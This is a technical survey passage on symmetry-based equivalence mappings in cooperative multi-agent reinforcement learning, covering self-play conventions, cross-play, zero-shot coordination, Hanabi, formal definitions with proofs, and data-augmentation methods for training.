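# Symmetry-based equivalence mappings in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the coordination conventions they shape

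## Conventions, self-play and the failure of independently trained partners

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment and share one reward. Teams trained this way often become very good, but they settle on private habits that work only because every member has them. For example, one team of drivers may learn that a green light means "go" while another learns that red does. A driver from the second team may be just as skilled but will still cause a crash when driving with the first.

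An equivalence mapping relabels a game, for instance by swapping red and green everywhere, without changing its rules or rewards. Researchers apply these mappings to agents to give an agent experience with partners whose habits differ from any it has met. Some want agents that drop arbitrary habits, while others want agents that can adapt to whatever habits a partner has. All of this work addresses one problem, which is that skilled teams fail to coordinate when their members swap partners.

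### States, histories and policies

The usual model of a cooperative game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step, each agent sees only part of the game's state, called its observation, and picks an action without a central controller to pool the observations and decide for everyone. The current state and all the agents' actions together determine the team's shared reward and the probability of each possible next state.

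A single observation rarely suffices for a good decision, so an agent bases its choice on its action-observation history: everything it has seen and done so far in the episode, an episode being one play of the game from start to finish. If $\tau^i$ is the history of agent $i$, its policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after that history. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n)$ is a set of such policies, one per agent, and its expected return is the total reward it earns on average:

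$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, lets later rewards count for less.

An agent can often see what its partner does, so an action can convey information in addition to its direct effect, and conventions help the partner interpret it. A convention, such as driving on the left, is a shared way of acting or signalling that works because the partner follows it too, though a different one would have worked as well. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) use the word for the interrelated parts of a policy that determine when to give a signal and how to respond to it. They point out that the absence of a signal is also informative, because the partner was presumably not in a situation that called for one.

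An arbitrary convention can seem like common sense to the agent using it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), language models play a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a lamp for free, or lose 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so removing the wall guarantees a score of 5. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that light on usually maps to "cat", after admitting that there was no inherent reason for it. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention.

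### What self-play misses

The standard way to train a team is self-play, in which one learning process controls all the members and increases $J(\pi)$. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Those are two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and their equilibria are interchangeable. A player can use its strategy from one optimal pair against an opponent's strategy from another pair without doing any worse.

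Cooperative games have no such guarantee. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe robots that meet head-on and must swerve. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of this in a one-round game. Two players simultaneously choose A, B or C, and the team earns the payoff-table entry for that pair of choices.

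| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Plays B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Plays C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play has two best outcomes, both players choosing A or both choosing B, and each earns 2. Swapping the names A and B leaves the game unchanged, so the random start of a training run determines which outcome the players learn. A player from an A team and a player from a B team earn −2 together. If half the runs end on A and half on B, then in a large population with random pairing, half the pairs match and half clash, so the average is 0. A C player earns only 1, but does so with any partner.

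Self-play nevertheless abandons C. If both members of a C team move a small share $m$ of their play from C to A, their return rises from 1 to $1 + m^2$, and it rises by the same amount if they both move towards B. A team that only ever plays with itself therefore has an incentive to drift towards A or B. But if an agent expects a stranger who plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, choosing A earns $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$, which beats the safe 1 from C only when $p$ is above three quarters. If the stranger is equally likely to play A or B, choosing A earns 0, so C is better.

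Settling on one of several interchangeable options, as the A and B teams do, goes by the name of symmetry breaking. It does no harm while the team stays together, which is why self-play scores do not reveal it. The test that does is cross-play, in which the members of a team come from separate training runs. For two joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in a two-player game, the cross-play score is the average over the two ways of seating them:

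$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big]$$

The subscript marks the training run and the superscript marks the seat. Papers usually print these scores as a square grid with the runs along both sides. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score as the mean of the other entries. It uses the difference between them to measure how much a method relies on arbitrary conventions. In the example, that gap is 2 for a large population of A and B teams and 0 for C teams.

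In practice, the separate runs nearly always use the same code with different random seeds, which takes little extra work. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, justified this shortcut by arguing that if runs of one method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents built in some other way, let alone with people. A good score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for working with such partners, as Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Failures on this test can be drastic well beyond toy games. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with partners from other seeds, according to figures Chirra and colleagues cite from the benchmark's paper.

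### Which stranger to expect

Two research problems deal with unfamiliar partners, and they differ in who the partner is.

Hu and colleagues introduced the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which several designers, such as car makers whose self-driving vehicles must share the road, will each build an agent for games they do not know yet. The designers can agree on a learning rule, but each then trains an agent alone to be easy to coordinate with, and the agents meet without having practised together. Treutlein and colleagues want the designers to agree only on high-level ideas, without sharing random seeds, parameters or code.

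In game theory this is a version of the equilibrium selection problem, in which players must work out which of several equally stable solutions to expect of each other. People often solve it with outside knowledge. In an example that goes back to Thomas Schelling, someone who has lost a friend in New York City can think of a famous spot and expect the friend to do the same. Hu and colleagues allow their agents to use only the structure of the game, meaning its dynamics and rewards, and not names or associations. In the three-option game, this structure is enough to single out option C but not to distinguish A from B.

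Ad hoc teamwork is the older problem, which Peter Stone and colleagues posed as a challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its assumptions: no prior coordination, teammates the learning agent cannot change, and a common objective. The teammates must be able to contribute, but they have not been trained to accommodate a newcomer. They may be people, hand-written programs, or self-play agents with private conventions.

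A best response is a policy that scores highest with a given partner or, on average, with a given set of partners. For a fixed partner policy $\pi_{-e}$, it is any policy $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi, \pi_{-e})$. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, notes that exact best responses are generally infeasible to compute in large games. Researchers therefore approximate them with reinforcement learning, typically by training one agent with a set of partners and then testing it with partners held out of training. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) describes generalising to the held-out partners as the main difficulty, since even simple games allow more conventions than any training set can hold.

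The two assumptions can lead to opposite behaviour, as Treutlein and colleagues illustrate with a game that Hu and colleagues devised. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, the team scores 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise it scores 0. Self-play teams always settle on one of the nine. An agent trained as a best response to many such teams also pulls one of the nine, and it matches a stranger one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. It would score 0 with the 0.9 lever, because nobody in that population pulls it. An agent built for zero-shot coordination expects its partner to reason the same way, so it pulls the 0.9 lever. It scores 0.9 with such a partner but 0 with a self-play agent. In the three-option game, both assumptions lead to the same choice, because C is also the best response to an even mix of A and B teams.

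Papers differ on what separates zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. Hu and colleagues add a second difference, that ad hoc agents usually learn about their teammates during play whereas a zero-shot agent arrives with a finished policy. Treutlein and colleagues soften this difference by pointing out that a finished policy can still contain instructions for forming a convention within an episode. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates have identical rewards. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, distinguish the two by the partner's training algorithm, which is the same as the agent's in zero-shot coordination but may differ in ad hoc play. This distinction is more useful for equivalence mappings because it determines whether an agent should avoid conventions or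 learn to recognise them.

### Hanabi

Most of the experiments use Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25, though some shuffles make this impossible. Players hold five cards each, or four when there are four or five players, and they hold them facing outwards so that they can see every hand except their own.

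On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens. It names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red". The team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. The card stays on its colour's stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card.

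Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, while it has 25 cards to play and each has both a colour and a rank. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, a player who is told that only one of their cards is red, when a red 1 would be playable, infers that it is the red 1, since there would be little reason to give the hint otherwise. Experienced players have written down whole systems of such inferences, and learning agents invent their own. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to tell its teammate that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, and another that used the different colours to indicate which card to play. Swapping two colours throughout does not change the game, so the second code has many equally good variants.

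Researchers follow two customs for scoring a game that ends with the third error. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, which give the team zero. Much of the earlier research, including a 2018 competition, let the team keep a point for each card already played, and Hu and colleagues did the same because they thought it fairer to agents meeting for the first time. A pair that makes its third error with twelve cards on the table scores 0 under one custom and 12 under the other, so averages from papers with different customs are not comparable. The choice hardly matters in self-play, where teammates do not misread each other, but it matters a great deal between strangers, because a misread hint leads a player to put down the wrong card. Dizdarević and colleagues, who count such games as zero, trained agents purely to imitate human three-player games, and about 71% of the games these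 agents played among themselves ended with a third error.

Hanabi became prominent partly because Bard and colleagues released a free implementation that takes about a tenth of a millisecond per turn. Players also can't chat, so they can signal only by using up a turn, and an agent has to work out why its partner made each move. Above all, experiments with the game showed clearly that agents trained by self-play can fail with unfamiliar partners. Computer players soon played almost perfectly with their own teammates, reaching an average of 24.61 points. But when Bard and colleagues mixed their ten best independently trained learners, each of which scored 20 or more with itself, some scored almost nothing with any other. When they tried pairing the learners with SmartBot, a hand-written program, SmartBot crashed every time because the learners made moves that its code assumed no player would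 make.

Rainbow, an agent that remembered only the last action, was an exception in that study. Its separate runs converged on nearly the same strategy, mostly hinting ranks to mark the newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues suspected that its short memory left it few strategies to choose from. It also scored lower in self-play, with 20.64 points in two-player games against 22.73 for the best learner with a longer memory, though that learner had trained on far more games.

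By 2026 several methods could train Hanabi agents to play well with partners trained from different random seeds, and researchers had added harder tests, including Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai. Hanabi still has the advantage of a large community of human players whose games are on record. Dizdarević and colleagues used about 148,000 of those games to build artificial partners that play in a human style. Chirra and colleagues observe that Hanabi players often agree on a written set of conventions before a game, even if they have never practised together. Zero-shot coordination leaves out this kind of agreement.

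## What an equivalence mapping is

Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, but swapping the 2s and 3s does not. The formal definition of an equivalence mapping gives a test for telling these cases apart.

### The definition

An equivalence mapping $\phi$ consists of three bijections, one each for relabeling a game's states, actions and observations. Each bijection rearranges the labels so that every item gets exactly one and no two items share one. Papers also write $\phi$ for each of the three bijections.

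Let $P$ give the probability of each next state, $O$ the probability of what the agents observe there, $R$ the reward, and $b_0$ the probability of starting in each state. The relabelling $\phi$ is an equivalence mapping if these equations hold for all states $s$ and $s'$, joint actions $a$ and joint observations $o$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) &= P(s' \mid s, a) && \text{(transitions)}\\
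O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s'), \phi(a)) &= O(o \mid s', a) && \text{(observations)}\\
R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) &= R(s, a) && \text{(rewards)}\\
b_0(\phi(s)) &= b_0(s) && \text{(starting distribution)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The transition condition requires a relabelled action in a relabelled state to lead to the relabelled next state with the same probability as before relabelling. Under the observation condition, the agents then see the relabelled version of what they would have seen. The reward condition keeps every reward the same, and the starting condition makes each starting state as likely as its relabelled counterpart.

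### Relabellings that pass and relabellings that fail

The three-option game has a single state and nothing to observe, so a mapping only has to preserve rewards. Swapping A and B for both players does this. C must keep its label, because a pair of Cs earns less than a pair of As or a pair of Bs. Forkel and colleagues therefore list only two mappings for this game: the swap and the identity, which relabels nothing. Swapping A and B for only the first player doesn't preserve rewards, because it turns the pair (A, A), worth 2, into (B, A), worth −2.

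Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move up, down, left or right in a room with its goal in the middle. Mirroring the room from top to bottom is an equivalence mapping if it also swaps "up" and "down". Otherwise the transition condition fails, because "up" reaches the goal from the cell below it but leads away from the goal in the mirror-image cell above it. The room also has a left-right mirror and a combination of both mirrors, which makes four mappings counting the identity.

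Small changes to the setup can stop the top-to-bottom mirror from being an equivalence mapping. Suppose the robot's only sensor detects a wall directly above it, so it reads "wall" in the top row and "clear" everywhere else. The mirror sends the top row to the bottom row, so it would have to map "wall" to "clear". The middle rows would require it to map "clear" to "clear" as well, so the mapping between observations would not be a bijection. If the robot instead has a symmetrical sensor but always starts in the top row, the mirror preserves the transitions, observations and rewards but not the starting distribution.

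For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the $5! = 120$ permutations of the five colours. Each permutation relabels the cards in every hand, the stacks, the discard pile and the colour hints, so "hint red" may become "hint green". The actions of playing or discarding the card in a given position do not change. All the conditions hold because every colour has the same ten cards and the same stacking rule.

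Ranks cannot be swapped in the same way. The deck has two 2s and two 3s of each colour, so swapping those ranks does not change the odds of any deal, and the condition on the starting distribution holds. But suppose the red 1 is on the table and a player puts down the red 2. The card stays and scores a point. The relabelled move is to put the red 3 on the red 1, and the team loses the card and a life, so the swap fails on both transitions and rewards. Swapping the 1s and the 5s fails on the starting distribution as well, because each colour has three 1s and only one 5.

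### How a mapping changes a policy

A mapping acts on an action-observation history by relabelling every action and observation in it, in order. If an agent's history $\tau$ contains a red hint and $\phi$ sends red to blue, then $\phi(\tau)$ contains a blue hint in the same place. The mapping acts on a policy by this rule:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

The new policy $\phi(\pi)$ is symmetry-equivalent to $\pi$. In the relabelled situation, it takes the relabelled version of the action $\pi$ would take in the original. An equivalent form of the rule is $\phi(\pi)(a \mid \tau) = \pi(\phi^{-1}(a) \mid \phi^{-1}(\tau))$, where $\phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\phi$. With this form, a program can run a relabelled agent without retraining it. The program applies $\phi^{-1}$ to what the agent has seen, lets the original policy choose an action, and applies $\phi$ to that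 action.

If $\phi$ sends red to blue, blue to green and green to red, and $\pi$ plays its newest card after a red hint, then $\phi(\pi)$ plays its newest card after a blue hint. The rest of this report uses this direction for $\phi(\pi)$, as do Hu and colleagues, Treutlein and colleagues, and Forkel and colleagues.

Other papers use different conventions, which matters when comparing formulas. In the training procedure of Hammond and colleagues, $\phi$ relabels what the agent sees and $\phi^{-1}$ converts its chosen action back. With the same three-colour cycle, that agent plays its newest card after a *green* hint, because $\phi$ turns green into red before the policy sees it. In the notation used here, the agent follows $\phi^{-1}(\pi)$. The paper's formula for a relabelled policy, $\hat\pi(\phi^{-1}(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$, applies $\phi$ to the history and $\phi^{-1}$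 to the action. Taken literally, it generally matches neither direction unless $\phi$ is its own inverse, as a swap of two colours is. The mismatch between $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ disappears when an experiment draws mappings uniformly at random from the full set, because each inverse is then as likely as the mapping it undoes.

### Why the whole team keeps its return and one member may not

Relabelling every member of a team with the same mapping does not change the team's expected return. Treutlein and colleagues prove this in full, and the argument is short. Let $h$ be a complete record of an episode, with its states, actions and observations. Its probability when the team follows $\pi$ is a product:

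$$\Pr_\pi(h) = b_0(s_0)\prod_t \Big[\prod_i \pi^i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)\Big]\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Now compare the probability of the relabelled record $\phi(h)$ when the team follows $\phi(\pi)$. The starting, transition and observation terms are equal to the originals by the conditions in the definition. The action terms are equal by the rule for relabelling a policy. Hence $\Pr_{\phi(\pi)}(\phi(h)) = \Pr_\pi(h)$. The reward condition gives both records the same total reward $G$. Since $\phi$ is a bijection, $\phi(h)$ runs through every possible record exactly once as $h$ does, and the sums agree:

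$$J(\phi(\pi)) = \sum_h \Pr_{\phi(\pi)}(\phi(h))\, G(\phi(h)) = \sum_h \Pr_\pi(h)\, G(h) = J(\pi)$$

The proof doesn't require the team members to have trained together, so it also applies when they come from separate training runs. A cross-play score therefore stays the same when both players go through the same relabelling.

The starting condition is necessary here, though Hu and colleagues did not include it in their original definition. In a corridor with the goal in the centre and a robot that always starts at the left end, mirroring preserves movement, sensing and rewards, but not the starting position. The policy "always move right" reaches the goal, but its mirror image, "always move left", pushes against the wall for the whole episode. The omission does no harm in Hanabi because the colour permutations satisfy the condition anyway.

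The proof fails if only one member is relabelled, because the second player's action terms become $\pi^2(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau))$, which need not equal $\pi^2(a \mid \tau)$. In the three-option game, swapping A and B for one member of an A team lowers the return from 2 to −2, but the same swap does not affect a C team. The loss from relabelling one member shows how much a team relies on the labels.

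It makes no difference which side of the partnership changes. Applying $\phi^{-1}$ to both members of the pair $(\phi(\pi^1), \pi^2)$ preserves its return and cancels the first member's relabelling:

$$J(\phi(\pi^1), \pi^2) = J(\pi^1, \phi^{-1}(\pi^2))$$

Relabelling an agent's colours therefore gives the same results as applying the inverse relabelling to its partner's colours. Hammond and colleagues point out that in larger teams, relabelling one agent has the same effect as applying the inverse relabelling to all its teammates. The teammates must share a single mapping, or they would stop understanding each other.

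### Groups and equivalence classes

The equivalence mappings of a game form a group. The identity is one of them, composing any two gives another, and each has an inverse that is also an equivalence mapping. Hu and colleagues use one consequence of this. Following every mapping in the set $\Phi$ with the same fixed mapping gives $\Phi$ again, possibly in a different order, so a partner relabelled uniformly at random is still relabelled uniformly at random after one more fixed relabelling.

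The group also divides policies into equivalence classes. Two policies belong to the same class if some mapping turns one into the other. The classes never overlap, because every mapping has an inverse and applying two mappings in turn gives another mapping. In the three-option game, "always A" and "always B" are in one class and "always C" is in a class of its own.

A class can be smaller than the set of mappings, since different mappings may produce the same policy. Let $\Phi_\pi$ be the mappings that leave $\pi$ unchanged. Two mappings $\phi$ and $\psi$ give the same copy of $\pi$ exactly when doing $\psi$ and then undoing $\phi$ leaves $\pi$ unchanged. Each copy therefore comes from the same number of mappings, namely $|\Phi_\pi|$, and the number of distinct copies is

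$$\frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi_\pi|}$$

Suppose a Hanabi team uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard your oldest card", and treats the other three colours alike. Of the $5! = 120$ colour permutations, the ones that leave this convention unchanged are those that keep red and blue in place, and there are $3! = 6$ of them because the other three colours can be permuted freely. The convention therefore has $120/6 = 20$ distinct copies, which matches a direct count of five choices for the "play" colour and four remaining for the "discard" colour. If two separately trained teams each settle on one of these copies at random, they agree one time in twenty.

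The same calculation works for other uses of colour.

| Convention | Permutations that leave it unchanged | Distinct copies |
|---|---|---|
| All colours treated alike | 120 | 1 |
| One colour with a special meaning | 4! = 24 | 5 |
| Two colours that share a special meaning | 2! × 3! = 12 | 10 |
| Two colours with different meanings | 3! = 6 | 20 |
| Five colours with five different meanings | 1 | 120 |

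These figures describe idealised conventions. A trained neural network rarely assigns exactly equal probabilities to situations that differ only in colour, so strictly it nearly always has 120 copies, even if many of them behave almost identically. A class also gives no information about conventions outside it. For example, no colour permutation turns a team that uses rank hints to mark playable cards into one that uses colour hints, although both may play well.

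### Exchanging players and comparing versions of a game

Hu and colleagues wrote their definition for players who share one set of actions and observations, and their mappings do not swap players. Forkel and colleagues also keep the players fixed but allow each one a separate relabelling. For games in which the legal actions vary, they also require the legal actions in a relabelled state to be the relabelled versions of those in the original state. This condition is necessary for the usual Hanabi software, which forbids a hint about a colour that the teammate does not hold.

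Treutlein and colleagues give a wider definition that also allows players to swap places. If a mapping sends player 1 to player 2, it must pair each of player 1's actions with one of player 2's, and likewise for observations. In the relabelled team, player 2 follows the relabelled version of player 1's policy. Their smallest example is a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the team earns 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 otherwise. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. There are four mappings, since the players may swap places or not and the lever labels may be swapped or not. The lever labels must be swapped for both players together, because otherwise the mapping would turn matching pulls into mismatched ones. The observations must be relabelled in the same way, because each player observes the other's lever.

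Whether a mapping may exchange players affects which conventions count as copies of each other. For example, two identical robots at opposite ends of a narrow passage might follow the convention that robot 1 goes first. A mapping that exchanges the robots and mirrors the passage turns this into "robot 2 goes first". If the players must stay fixed, no relabelling maps one convention to the other.

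In many games, the players cannot be exchanged. In two-player Hanabi, if the same seat always moves first, exchanging the seats breaks that rule. A shared reward does not guarantee that players are interchangeable. If two players each choose 0 or 1 and the team's reward equals player 1's choice, player 2 has no influence on the reward, so no relabelling can swap their roles.

The definition by Treutlein and colleagues also covers relabellings between two different descriptions of a game. Suppose two designers each program the game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, and one designer numbers the 0.9 lever 10 while the other numbers it 1. The two programs are formally different Dec-POMDPs, but a relabelling that satisfies all the conditions, called an isomorphism, translates one into the other. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a game to itself, which is the same as an equivalence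 mapping if equivalence mappings may also swap players.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that any two isomorphisms between the same pair of games differ by exactly one automorphism, so there are as many ways to translate between two descriptions of a game as the game has symmetries. In the lever game, the designers can identify each other's 0.9 lever from the rewards. But with the players fixed, there are $9! = 362{,}880$ equally valid ways to match the other nine levers, and the designers have no basis in the game for choosing one.

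### Older definitions

The idea that a solution should not depend on names comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made it part of their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Their isomorphisms also allow rescaling the payoffs, such as doubling every reward, since this does not affect which policies are better than others. Treutlein and colleagues leave rescaling out for simplicity.

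In 2012 Byung Kon Kang and Kee-Eung Kim defined automorphisms for partially observable stochastic games, which are like Dec-POMDPs except that each player may have its own reward. They used the symmetries to reduce the size of these models. Treutlein and colleagues applied this definition to games with a shared reward and extended it to isomorphisms. They note that finding all automorphisms is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes.

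Harsanyi and Selten's symmetries differ from equivalence mappings when a game lasts several steps. Treutlein and colleagues compare the two in a two-round game with ten equal levers, where the team again earns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. An equivalence mapping relabels the levers once for the whole episode, so a lever that both players pull in the first round keeps the same label in the second. Players who match by luck in the first round can therefore repeat their choice and earn 1 in the second.

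Harsanyi and Selten instead split each player into separate agents, one for each situation the player might face. A symmetry can then rename the second-round levers independently of the first-round ones. A strategy that respects all these symmetries has to choose at random again in the second round, so the players match one time in ten and score −0.8 on average in that round. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that this approach has too many symmetries, which stop players from using what they have just learned about each other.

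### Preserving every component is more than necessary

The definition requires a relabelling to preserve each part of the game separately, although researchers mostly care about the returns of policies. In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) call a relabelling that preserves the transitions, observations and rewards one by one a componentwise environment automorphism. Their weaker notion, a policy-evaluation symmetry, requires only that, for every policy, the relabelled policy has the same values in the relabelled situations. A value here is the expected reward from a given state and set of histories onwards. Wang and Lawry prove that every componentwise automorphism is a policy-evaluation symmetry but that the reverse is false.

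Their counterexample has two players who each choose 0 or 1 in each of two rounds. After each round the game moves to state L, M or H, which adds 0, 1 or 2 respectively to both players' rewards. If player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1, the three states are equally likely. If player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0, L and H each have probability 5/12 and M has probability 1/6. Exchanging the players changes the transition probabilities, so the exchange fails the componentwise test.

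It still preserves every value. The next state adds 1 on average in both cases, since $\tfrac{1}{3}(0 + 1 + 2) = 1$ and $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 2 = 1$. The players' next observations also have the same overall distribution in both cases. Because the current state does not affect where the game goes next, expected reward depends only on this average and this distribution.

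Each player in this example receives its own reward, so the game is not a Dec-POMDP. If both players instead receive the sum of the two rewards, the exchange still preserves all values, by another of Wang and Lawry's theorems, and the transition probabilities are as unequal as before.

A relabelling that fails the componentwise test may therefore still be safe to use if only expected return matters. Wang and Lawry treat the starting distribution separately because they define values for particular states. A policy-evaluation symmetry preserves a team's expected return only if it also preserves the probability of each starting state. Even then, it can change how much returns vary. Researchers can check the componentwise conditions directly against a game's rules, whereas Wang and Lawry give no general procedure for finding or verifying the wider set of symmetries.

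## Generating symmetry-equivalent experience

An equivalence mapping turns a policy into others that are equally good. To help an agent learn, it must also change the agent's training data. A training program can apply a mapping during play, to records of finished play, or in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

### Relabelling during play

During play, a wrapper, which is a layer of code between an agent and the game, applies the mapping. At the start of an episode, the program draws a mapping $\phi$. The wrapper relabels every observation with $\phi$ and translates every chosen action back with $\phi^{-1}$. For example, if $\phi$ swaps red and green, the agent's red hint reaches its teammate as a green one.

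The agent stores the relabelled history and learns from it. Hammond and colleagues point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm works with the wrapper because the game's rules and rewards are unchanged. They wrap only the learning agent, which takes one translation per step instead of one per teammate. This also works when the teammate is a physical robot whose inputs and outputs the programmer cannot intercept. The drawback is that agents have to play every relabelled episode from start to finish.

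### Relabelling stored play

Many learners keep a replay buffer of past transitions. A transition records one step of a game: the state $s$, joint action $a$, reward $r$, next state $s'$ and observations $o$. A program can add the copy $(\phi(s), \phi(a), r, \phi(s'), \phi(o))$ to the buffer without playing another step.

The definition of an equivalence mapping guarantees that the copied transition is valid. A team that took the joint action $\phi(a)$ in state $\phi(s)$ would earn the same reward $r$, and it would reach $\phi(s')$ and observe $\phi(o)$ with the same probability that a team taking $a$ in $s$ would reach $s'$ and observe $o$.

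The program must relabel everything in the record that the mapping affects. In *ESP*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) rotate a navigation task in which agents move around a flat area. A clockwise quarter-turn changes the velocity $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, so the action "right" has to become "down".

They also prove that the copies lead to the right values. Let $Q_m(s, a)$ be the highest return the team can expect from joint action $a$ in state $s$ with $m$ further steps to come, and let $V_m(s)$ be its maximum over joint actions. With no further steps, $Q_0$ is just the reward, which $\phi$ preserves. If the claim holds for $m-1$, then $V_{m-1}(\phi(s')) = V_{m-1}(s')$, and

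$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_m(\phi(s), \phi(a)) &= R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a))\, V_{m-1}(\phi(s'))\\
&= R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{m-1}(s') = Q_m(s, a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The equality holds in the limit as $m \to \infty$, so it also holds for the optimal values $Q^*$. Off-policy learners can use the copies directly because they can learn from data that another policy produced. Q-learning, for example, estimates an action's value from the reward and the best value available in the next state, regardless of which policy chose the action.

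### One mapping for the team or one for each agent

The argument above involves relabeling the joint action as a whole. Suppose that in the record of the three-option game, both players choose A and earn 2. The table shows how this record changes when a program swaps A and B for both players or for only one.

| Swap A and B for | Joint action in the copy | Reward in the copy | Reward the game would pay |
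|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | (B, B) | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1 only | (B, A) | 2 | −2 |
| Player 2 only | (A, B) | 2 | −2 |

Applying one symmetry mapping to every agent's part of a stored game gives an accurate record of play under a different convention. If each agent's part is mapped separately, the result is a joint action that nobody played, paired with the reward for the original one. In a longer game, the later steps can be wrong too. If a program changes the colours in Alice's hints but not in Bob's replies, Bob would have read the hint differently and played another card, so the rest of the stored game would never have happened. Using separate mappings therefore requires the agents to play new games, with each agent's mapping applied to its observations and actions during play, as in other-play.

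Fresh play also produces clashes between conventions, which whole-team copies never contain. Suppose a team plays A, and each player stores only its own action and the shared reward. With copies, A and B both earn 2 in the buffer, so both look better than C, which earns 1. But in every record of B, the partner had also switched to B. If each player plays afresh under its own random swap, the two clash half the time, and C becomes the better choice, just as it is with a stranger who is equally likely to play A or B. A critic (a network that estimates values during training) avoids the false conclusion if it sees both players' actions, because it learns that the pairs (A, A) and (B, B) are each worth 2, but it still learns nothing about (A, B).

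A similar constraint applies to generated data that do not come from symmetries. *MASTARS* (2026) uses a generative model to add synthetic episodes to a fixed multi-agent dataset. It describes a trade-off in which generating the agents' behaviour independently, jointly, or naively one agent after another sacrifices at least one of diversity, coordination and coherence.

### Learners that need data from their current policy

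On-policy learners, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its multi-agent version MAPPO, improve a policy using actions that the policy has just taken. PPO weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. A relabelled action causes a problem for this ratio because the old policy might have given it a probability near zero.

Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, derive the right ratio for a single robot. A relabelled copy of data from the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a sample from $\phi(\pi_{\text{old}})$, which takes $\phi(a)$ in $\phi(s)$ as often as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ takes $a$ in $s$. The denominator should therefore keep the original probability:

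$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\phi(a) \mid \phi(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

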